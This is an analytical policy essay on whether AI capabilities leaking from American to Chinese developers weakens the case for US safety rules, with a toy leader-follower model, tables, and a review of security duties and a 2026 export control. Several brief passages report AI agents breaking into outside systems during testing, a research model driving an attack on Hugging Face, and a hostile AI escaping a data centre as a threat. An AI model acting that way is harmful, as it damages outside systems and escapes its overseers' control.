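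Test scores may also overstate the ability of models distilled from a stronger one, because developers have good reason to query the stronger model about the skills that popular tests measure. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 has high general scores but poor results at hacking. V4 Pro's weaker performance on private tests fits the same pattern, but training on material that resembles the public tests, or choosing which results to publish, could produce that pattern without any distillation. The researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that Moonshot had time to learn much from Fable 5, which came out about a month before Kimi K3.

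The length of a follower's lag doesn't show how much it copied. Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a test of machine-learning code, while DeepSeek took four months to release a rival to o1-preview. DeepSeek may have copied more than Meta did, or it may have been a stronger developer with an easier problem.

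## Whether leakage answers the objection

The leakage reply holds that because AI capabilities reach rivals anyway, a country loses less by regulating than critics fear. People use it to make three different claims:

1. A lead that a country gains by moving faster fades within months.
2. When the leader slows down, the follower slows down too.
3. Critics contradict themselves if they say both that China copies its progress and that China would overtake a slower United States.

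One can be true without the others, and the first two can conflict. If American leads fade because Chinese researchers make many discoveries of their own, China would keep advancing at about the same speed while the United States slowed down.

### How long an advantage lasts

Abiri argues that leads fade, citing how quickly Chinese models have closed the gap with American ones in test scores. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. He gives several causes, including more efficient training, open publication and researchers changing employers.

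Scores like these exaggerate the change, because two models that both get most questions right can't be far apart in score. Measured in time, the lead has shrunk and grown but has not disappeared. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, ChinaTalk editor Jordan Schneider estimates that since ChatGPT came out, the lag has fallen from 18 months to nine, risen to 12, and fallen again to perhaps six.

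So Chinese developers soon match each American model, but by then American developers usually have a better one. Abiri is probably right that speeding up once gives a country only a temporary advantage. A country that is permanently faster can still keep a longer lead, even if rivals copy every advance. By the same reasoning, the damage from a single one-month delay caused by regulation also fades.

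Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the risk if it brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. But David Sacks, quoted by 80,000 Hours, says that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". Anthropic says the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, if they stop distillation and the evasion of export controls.

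Months would matter most if AI began to improve itself, but a reader's comment on Strange Loop Canon argues that the winner would be the developer whose AI improves fastest, not necessarily the first to reach that point. Suppose one developer's AI doubles in capability every month. A rival starts six months later, when the leader's AI is already 64 times as capable as when it started, but the rival's AI doubles four times every three months. The rival catches up two years after the leader started, and then pulls ahead. The reader admits that the argument might fail if the leader used its head start to hold others back, for example by getting rich and buying up the chips.

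Alvin Wang Graylin, a senior fellow at the Asia Society, doubts that self-improvement would bring such power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he argues that even an extremely intelligent system needs data, tools and physical experiments to discover anything new, and that these take time. His argument is more convincing for medicine than for software, where an AI can run its experiments on a computer. A temporary lead in hacking could still be decisive if a few months were enough to cripple a rival.

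### The speedboat and the water skier

Matt Sheehan compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (Business Standard, 2026), a Conversation article by an international relations scholar, uses his analogy to argue that American regulation would slow China too. Chinese developers have about a tenth of America's computing power, so they rely on distillation, which ties their progress to that of American models. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (Hindustan Times) adds that a skier may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

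The way developers now train models gives the analogy some support. According to Hindustan Times, American companies spend more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as a difficult mathematics problem, and learns from its successes and failures. Developers at the frontier need a lot of computing power for this because they have no better model to learn from. A follower can instead train on a better model's finished answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

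Developers that are behind have other advantages besides distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. A developer a few months behind can use methods others have proven, and can buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of what the leaders paid. ChinaTalk puts China's lag at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 without drafting. Hindustan Times cites a similar estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that the gap could almost double without distillation.

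Copied abilities also spread inside China. CNAS, a Washington think tank on national security, notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distil from that developer (CNAS, 2026). An American company that stops five Chinese rivals from distilling its model may therefore still help all five if a sixth succeeds.

The water skier comparison understates what Chinese developers can do on their own, though. Hindustan Times itself says that much of China's progress is homegrown, and that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference. Graylin cites a Chinese food delivery company that trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights entirely on Huawei's chips and came within a few months of the American frontier. The company may also have learned from American models, so the example is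 better evidence of what China's chips can do than of China's independence from American AI.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) distinguishes three ways for a developer with little computing power to compete. It can discover better methods faster than its richer rivals, reproduce their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Only discovery could take it past the frontier, since the other two mainly help it catch up. Even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the rival kept advancing.

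Epoch AI doubts that developers with less computing power discover new methods faster. Experiments use a lot of computing power, richer companies can pay for the best researchers, and notable advances such as reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. This is a good reason to think that China won't overtake an American industry running at full speed. It is a weaker reason to think China wouldn't overtake one that had slowed down, because China would only have to beat the slower pace.

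### A small model of leader and follower

A simple mathematical model can illustrate how much a slower leader would hold back a follower that does some research of its own, but all the values in it are assumptions.

Measure capability in points. The leader gains *g* points a year. The follower gains *s* points a year from its own research, plus *k* times the gap between them, because a larger gap leaves it more to copy. The gap therefore changes each year by

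*g* − *s* − *k* × gap

This expression is positive when the gap is small, so the leader pulls away, and negative when the gap is large, so the follower catches up. The gap settles where the expression equals zero, at (*g* − *s*) ÷ *k*. Dividing the gap by *g* gives the lead in years.

Suppose *g* is 15, *s* is 5 and *k* is 2. The gap settles at (15 − 5) ÷ 2 = 5 points, which is a third of the leader's yearly progress, or four months. The follower then also gains 15 points a year, 5 from its own research and 10 from copying.

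If the leader slows by 10%, to 13.5 points a year, the gap shrinks to 4.25 points. The follower still gains 5 points a year from its own research but has less to copy, so it also slows to 13.5 points a year. The lead is then 3.8 months. If the leader halves its pace, the lead falls to two months. The follower overtakes only if the leader's pace drops below 5 points a year.

If the follower does more research and copies less, with *s* at 12 and *k* at 0.6, the gap is still (15 − 12) ÷ 0.6 = 5 points and the lead is still four months. But a 10% slowdown now cuts the lead to 2.2 months, and a leader that slows by more than 20% eventually loses its lead.

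The table adds a follower that does no research of its own. For each case, the table shows either the size of the lead once it stops changing or the time the follower takes to catch up.

| Leader's yearly gain | Follower only copies (*s* = 0, *k* = 3) | Follower mostly copies (*s* = 5, *k* = 2) | Follower mostly does its own research (*s* = 12, *k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
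| 13.5 points (10% slower) | 4 months | 3.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 7.5 points (50% slower) | 4 months | 2 months | Level after 10 months |
| 3 points (80% slower) | 4 months | Level after 11 months | Level after 6 months |

A follower that only copies is like Sheehan's water skier, staying four months behind however slowly the leader goes. But if the follower does any research of its own, slowing down shortens the leader's lead, and the more research the follower does, the faster the lead shrinks.

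Half of any change in the gap happens within about four months if the follower mostly copies, but takes about 14 months if it mostly does its own research. A temporary slowdown would therefore shrink the lead less than the table suggests, especially against a follower that copies little. The extra lead from a burst of speed fades at the same rate, so Abiri's claim that leads vanish within months depends on heavy copying. If the follower mostly does its own research, half of the extra lead would remain after more than a year.

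The model also limits how much of its lead the leader would lose to a small but permanent slowdown. If safety rules slowed the leader's research by 2.5%, its lead over a rival whose speed didn't depend on the leader's would shrink by about nine days a year until it was gone. In the model, the total loss levels off at about a day and a half if the rival mostly copies, and at about 12 days if it mostly does its own research.

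The four-month lead, like the lags that researchers publish, is backward-looking: it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. In the model, the two gaps are the same as long as both sides keep their pace. But if the leader stopped completely, the follower that mostly copies would need almost seven months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. The follower that mostly does its own research would need only four and a half months.

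### Whether the follower would change course

The model holds *s* constant, but a follower might do more research of its own if the leader stalled. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one report, he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that it would be hard to "truly surpass" the original.

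Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, expressed a similar worry in 2024, saying that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". Some Chinese developers seem to copy because it is quick, even though they could do original work. If American models improved more slowly, copying them would be less useful, and these developers would have more reason to spend their computing power on research.

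The Chinese government might also step in. Rohit Krishnan makes this argument in Strange Loop Canon against Astral Codex Ten, which describes China's strategy as "fast follow". He points out that China already leads in electric vehicles and solar panels, and that its government has an extraordinary record of redirecting capital when it sees a strategic opportunity. A fairly small shift could be enough. In the model, if the leader halved its pace and the follower raised *s* from 5 to 8, the follower would overtake the leader instead of staying two months behind.

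But China can redirect money much faster than it can obtain chips. Schneider estimates that the rest of the world has 10 or 12 times as much computing power as China, and expects computing power to matter more in the long run than who has the best model. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that export controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. More money would help them, but each extra dollar would buy less research than in America.

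American breakthroughs also influence what Chinese companies work on. AI Under Heaven cites a source familiar with DeepSeek who said that without ChatGPT, the company would probably be making self-driving cars by now. DeepSeek had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. A slower American industry would give Chinese developers fewer hints about which new ideas are worth pursuing, but they would keep what they already know, and improving language models is now an obvious goal.

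If China did overtake the United States, American developers could copy Chinese ones. Epoch AI notes that methods already spread in both directions, and that open models make copying easier. The United States might therefore not lose the lead permanently, provided that Chinese developers kept publishing and the United States could lift the rules that had slowed its own developers. Neither would help much if China took the lead just as AI began to improve itself.

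### Whether critics contradict themselves

mtslive's *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, notes that some people say both that China would overtake a slower United States and that Chinese developers have progressed by learning from American models. If American progress drives Chinese progress, slowing American models might slow AI everywhere without a treaty.

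The US government and Anthropic have each taken both positions. President Trump says that regulation would let China gain the advantage, but in September US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and called this the "core" of the companies' strategy. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close by evading export controls and distilling American models. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Qian quotes, that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

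These positions don't strictly contradict each other. A follower can owe most of its progress to copying and still do enough research to overtake a leader that slows down a great deal. In the model, the follower falls behind if the leader's pace stays above *s* and draws level if it doesn't. The leader can therefore slow by at most (*g* − *s*) ÷ *g* without being overtaken, which is also the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. For example, the leader can slow by up to two thirds if copying provides two thirds of the follower's progress, but by only a fifth if copying provides a fifth.

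This makes the charge of inconsistency more precise. Someone who thinks that China copies most of its progress can consistently warn against halting American research, but can't easily claim that a rule costing a few percent would lose the race. Similarly, a defender of regulation who praises the originality of Chinese researchers has less reason to expect China to slow down if America does.

Amodei treats the lead as a limit on total delay, so a seven-month lead would allow seven months of delay. This is correct if Chinese developers keep their pace whatever American companies do. If their pace depends on American models, American delays slow them down too, and the lead allows more than seven months.

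Copying could still make overtaking easier later. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers seem to have copied American models most heavily in coding. AI research is mostly software work, so a model that codes well can help its developer build the next one. Copied coding ability would then raise *s*, and a Chinese industry that had depended on American models for years might need them much less by the time the United States slowed down. So the share of past progress that China copied is an uncertain guide to what it could do alone.

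Nobody has measured even that past share well. The mtslive essay acknowledges that its evidence is mostly a few social media posts, and it proposes a new statistic for how much of each foreign model's ability comes from what American models have made public.

### Slowing release but not research

A rule can delay the release of new models while letting their developers continue research. This may protect the lead better than slowing both, because Chinese developers can't distil a model they can't access. Epoch AI makes a similar point about companies that keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers.

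ChinaTalk gives the example of American developers holding back each model for an extra six months. If learning from American models is worth about six months of progress to China, the delay would take away roughly that much, and the balance between the countries' public models might hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it.

The small model supports this if the follower can copy only released models. The follower settles four months behind the newest public model, as before, but the leader's best internal model is now further ahead of the public one. Each extra month of delay eventually adds a month to the internal lead. The benefit is smaller if capability also leaks from inside companies through theft or departing staff. If half the copying happened that way, each month of delay would add only half a month.

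The American lead in publicly released models would shrink at first, because Chinese developers would keep releasing new models while American developers waited to release theirs. The lead would recover only as Chinese developers ran short of new American models to learn from. Public tests could make the rule look like a failure for several months, and a government worried about the race might repeal it before the lead recovered.

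American developers would lose sales while they waited, although according to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies would not necessarily get them. ChinaTalk also notes that delaying release would not slow the growth of capabilities, so safety researchers would have more time to test a particular model but not more time before a more powerful one existed. Nor would a delay do anything about dangers inside the laboratory. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during testing, so a rule on release alone would not have stopped them.

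### How fast China could go alone

ChinaTalk also considers rules that slow research directly, by limiting developers' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. It concludes that such limits would significantly reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Its argument relies on an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that China has made up about half of that lead through distillation.

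Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of computing power adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. If American developers gave up half of their computing power, they would lose about that much of their lead. This loss is much smaller than people might expect, which is why ChinaTalk thinks the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

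But the institute's figure estimates how far behind China would be without distillation, and a country can be 13 months behind while improving as fast as the leader. If both countries' computing power grew at the same rate, then by the institute's reasoning they would also improve at the same rate, and China would stay 13 months behind. If America then halved its pace, it would lose six months of progress a year, and China could catch up without distillation in 26 months. If America slowed by only 10%, China would need almost 11 years. Unlike the model above, this calculation assumes that copying brings China closer to the American level but doesn't give it a base for its own discoveries.

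China's computing power may grow more slowly than America's. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that export controls and the boom in American data centres could widen the gap over the next two or three years. In that case Chinese developers would also fall behind in their own research, and the United States could slow down further without losing its lead.

Recent changes could help test how much Chinese developers depend on American models. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic, early evidence suggests new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If Chinese models kept improving at their old speed, that would suggest their developers need American models less than Sheehan's analogy implies. But the United States also tightened its limits on rented computing power in November 2026, so either change could cause a slowdown. The defences may also let some data through,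 and Chinese developers can keep learning from data they already have.

Critics of regulation are right that China does its own research, and that a deep or long American slowdown could lose the United States its lead. But because the two countries' progress is linked, as defenders argue, a rule that slows American research by a few percent would probably shorten the lead by only days or weeks. The two sides disagree mainly about stronger measures, such as halving the pace of research. Whether the United States could keep its lead under those measures depends mainly on how fast Chinese developers would improve without new American models to learn from. The size of the lead doesn't show how fast that would be, since a follower could be four months behind whether it mostly copies or mostly does its own research.

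## Whether rules can reduce leakage, or leakage makes rules futile

Leakage can support arguments both for and against safety rules. The argument for them is that they could protect the American lead, because a developer that has to secure its models against misuse and escape also secures them against spies. The argument against them is that they are futile, because models beyond the reach of American law soon offer the same capabilities.

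### What the security duties require

Astral Codex Ten argues that some safety rules could also reduce leakage. Security that stops a hostile AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also stops Chinese spies from hacking their way in, and the essay calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books. Safety campaigners also want chips to carry location tags, which would help governments monitor a future pause in AI development and make smuggling harder. The essay concludes that it is too early to say whether safety rules will slow America down or speed it up relative to China.

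SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. It only requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from tampering or transfer by insiders and outsiders. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the developer may not make materially false statements about following the framework, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

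New York nearly went further than California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the bill New York's legislature passed required reasonable cybersecurity protections, so the state could have acted against a company with poor security even if it had broken no promise. The amended law instead requires a framework like California's.

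Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that the two states' laws make "generic demands" and ask for "abstract cyber defenses". *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) proposes specific federal standards for companies above SB 53's thresholds, which can afford to meet them. He thinks that if Congress does not act, the cybersecurity agency CISA may be able to impose security measures itself, as the Transportation Security Administration did for pipelines and railways, or at least require developers to report breaches.

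The EU's code of practice is much more specific. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code must decide which attackers it intends to stop and take measures to stop them. It must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the files, set up alerts for unauthorised copying, check the backgrounds of staff with access and test its own defences, or use other measures that achieve the same objectives. It must also report a theft of weights to the EU's AI Office within five days, whereas California requires a report only if someone was hurt.

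Even the EU code doesn't clearly require enough security to stop a state. Every signatory must plan for an outside attacker comparable to ten experienced professionals with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. An intelligence service can spend far more and wait much longer. The code also covers insiders, including spies who have joined the staff, and "other expected threat actors". A developer of a very capable model should probably count states among these, but the code lets the developer decide. RAND's report on securing weights, which the code cites as relevant guidance, concluded that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment.

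These duties also deal mainly with the theft of model weights. Linwei Ding took plans for chips and software from Google, not weights, and a company that distils a model needs only accounts that can query it. Lohn said it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation by a rival. He also doubted whether a Senate bill introduced that month, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, was strong enough.

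Lohn adds that withholding a model makes it more attractive to thieves. When he testified in April 2026, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do. A rule that delays release may protect the lead by denying distillers access, but it works best if the developer can keep the weights safe until then. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, would have a regulator verify a company's security before authorising a training run. That would guard against theft from the start, but making developers wait before training is one of the most damaging kinds of delay.

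Oversight could even increase leakage. The EU code requires developers to give the AI Office unredacted reports that include a high-level description of the techniques they plan to use over the next six months. The AI Office can also ask for a detailed description of a model's architecture. Officials must by law keep this confidential, but a spy who broke into the office could learn about several companies at once. Outside evaluators may also need deeper access than customers get, and the code acknowledges the security risk.

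### How much leakage a rule would have to prevent

In the simple model of a leader and a follower, a rule that halved leakage would halve *k*, the measure of how readily the follower copies. For the follower that mostly copies, *k* would fall from 2 to 1 and the gap would settle at (15 − 5) ÷ 1 = 10 points. That is eight months of the leader's progress, up from four. If the rule also slowed the leader by 10%, the gap would be 8.5 points, or 7.6 months at the slower pace.

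| Effect of the rule | Lead if the follower mostly copies | Lead if the follower mostly does its own research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months |
| Leader 10% slower | 3.8 months | 2.2 months |
| Leakage halved | 8 months | 8 months |
| Leakage halved and leader 10% slower | 7.6 months | 4.4 months |

The lead over the follower that mostly copies would take about eight months to grow from four months to six.

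No evidence yet shows that a legal duty has halved leakage. Anthropic reports the largest reduction, claiming that its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it had its own commercial reasons to build them. Rivals may also learn almost as much from less data, since they can concentrate on the most useful questions. No frontier developer has confirmed that a rival stole its weights, so nobody can say how much of China's progress better security would have prevented. If theft made up a tenth of all copying and a rule halved theft, *k* would fall by 5% and the lead would rise from 4 months to 4.2.

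A small reduction could still be worthwhile, because the rules probably impose only a small burden. Suppose a rule slowed the leader's research by 2.5%. To keep the lead at four months, it would have to reduce leakage by only 1.3% if the follower mostly copies, or by about 10% if the follower mostly does its own research. For a 10% slowdown, the required reductions are about 6% and 44%, respectively. If the follower mostly copies, a rule that *increased* leakage by 5%, perhaps by concentrating secrets in a poorly guarded office, would shorten the lead about as much as slowing the leader by 10%.

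Whether a security duty helps preserve the lead therefore depends on its details. SB 53's duty is cheap, but it may add little to what the large developers already did. The EU code could prevent more theft if companies take the threat of state attackers seriously.

### The futility argument

Chinese developers publish models that trail the American frontier by several months, and no American law can recall them. The argument goes that if a safety rule stops an American model from helping someone attack a power grid, that person can wait for a Chinese model that will.

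The EU code accepts part of this reasoning. It exempts a model from the security duties if anyone can download a more capable one, because guarding the weaker one would achieve little. California's SB 53 treats dangerous information differently. It disregards what a model reveals if the same information is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. An American developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a Chinese one gives the same answers.

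Safety rules can be useful even if they can't keep a capability away from everyone permanently. A delay of a few months helps if defenders spend it repairing their systems. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes software flaws found with AI to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement contained no information about how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

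Speed matters because defenders often install patches late. Lohn explains that some systems are hard to shut down and that updates occasionally crash computers. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. He warns that an American lead in finding flaws could inadvertently give adversaries "a deluge of intrusion tools". Extra months help only if organisations use the time to install patches as well as write them.

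Rules on frontier models still cover the most dangerous ones. Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models at attacking the Chrome browser, so an attacker who had to rely on it would have been weaker. Later open models will probably do as well as the American ones did, but by then the best models will be better still. Testing the best American models also gives governments several months' warning of what open models may be able to do.

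Some duties don't depend on containing a capability. OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face found that the main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The existence of a Chinese open model would not have made that accident less likely or less damaging. California requires developers to summarize the risks from internal use, a rule aimed at this kind of danger. Incident reports also help officials and other developers learn from failures, regardless of what foreign companies release.

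### Whom withholding delays

The futility argument treats everyone who might use a model alike. Commey's mathematical study of open-weight release separates sophisticated adversaries, such as states, from defenders and opportunistic attackers. If a developer withholds a model, each group has to find a substitute, such as through theft, distillation or a foreign release. In the study's baseline, this takes sophisticated adversaries about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get a substitute.

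The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is one divided by its average waiting time in years. After one year, that chance is 39% for sophisticated adversaries, 50% for defenders and close to 100% for opportunistic attackers. On these assumptions, withholding a model delays opportunistic attackers most and sophisticated adversaries least.

Publishing the weights would therefore help defenders more than it helped states, but it would help casual criminals most of all. Commey compares four policies on this basis:

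- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- **Defenders first:** selected defenders get the model early, and the public gets the weights later.
- **Open weights with safeguards:** anyone can download the model, which refuses some requests by default.
- **Open weights with minimal restrictions:** anyone can download the model, which has few or no safeguards.

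The second policy does best in the baseline, with a private period of 1.72 years. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6%, defenders-first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and in 32.3% when he widened them. He chose the values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

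The study also gives a formula for the chance that a private period succeeds, meaning that defenders deploy protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the weights become public. With the baseline values, defenders need about five months on average, and a six-month private period succeeds about 60% of the time. In one of Commey's less hopeful examples, defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months, so even a one-year private period succeeds only 11% of the time.

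The futility argument is strongest when a government already has an adequate substitute for the model. Withholding the model then does not weaken that government and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding can still be justified if it prevents enough casual misuse or irreversible harm. But the futility argument is about withholding weights, which the state laws do not require. A developer could publish its weights and still have to test the model and report incidents.

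### The export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to block foreign access to two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that week (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Both were versions of the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against some hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group of customers.

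On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

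Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached the government through Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic called the problem narrow and the order disproportionate.

Other accounts differ. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that a security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research. According to one report, based on a single source, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

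The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The company's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, after 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

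Competitors used the shutdown in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence. The company promised borderless access to a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser insist that the timing was no coincidence.

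They may be right about the marketing, but Z.AI can't have built GLM-5.2 overnight in response to the order. The model was also a poor replacement for Mythos 5 in hacking, since it got less than half as far as the best American models in AISI's simulated network attack. For ordinary business software, the promise that nobody could switch the model off may have mattered more than its scores.

There is no good measure of how many customers left. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Chinese open models grew there from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Their article appeared on July 1, less than three weeks after the order, so the order can't explain most of that growth.

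The episode is good evidence that abruptly withdrawing a model does harm. It gives foreign governments and companies a reason not to depend on American AI, and American customers lost access too. The order may also have slowed research, because for two weeks it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, though some of them are American citizens, whom the order did not cover. None of the three state safety laws does anything similar.

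Requiring a company to test a model or report an incident does not take a product away from anyone, so the episode is weak evidence of how customers would react to such a rule. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves oppose restricting foreign access but favour regulating AI at home, and they point out that more than 700 generative AI models had completed China's filing process by the end of 2025. The episode is more comparable to the use of powers to stop a release or recall a model. A recall could disrupt customers' work just as the June order did, while customers can't yet depend on a model that is held back before release. The European Commission has had the power to order a recall since August 2026. Clear criteria and advance notice would make a recall less alarming to customers, and Lutnick's letter included neither.
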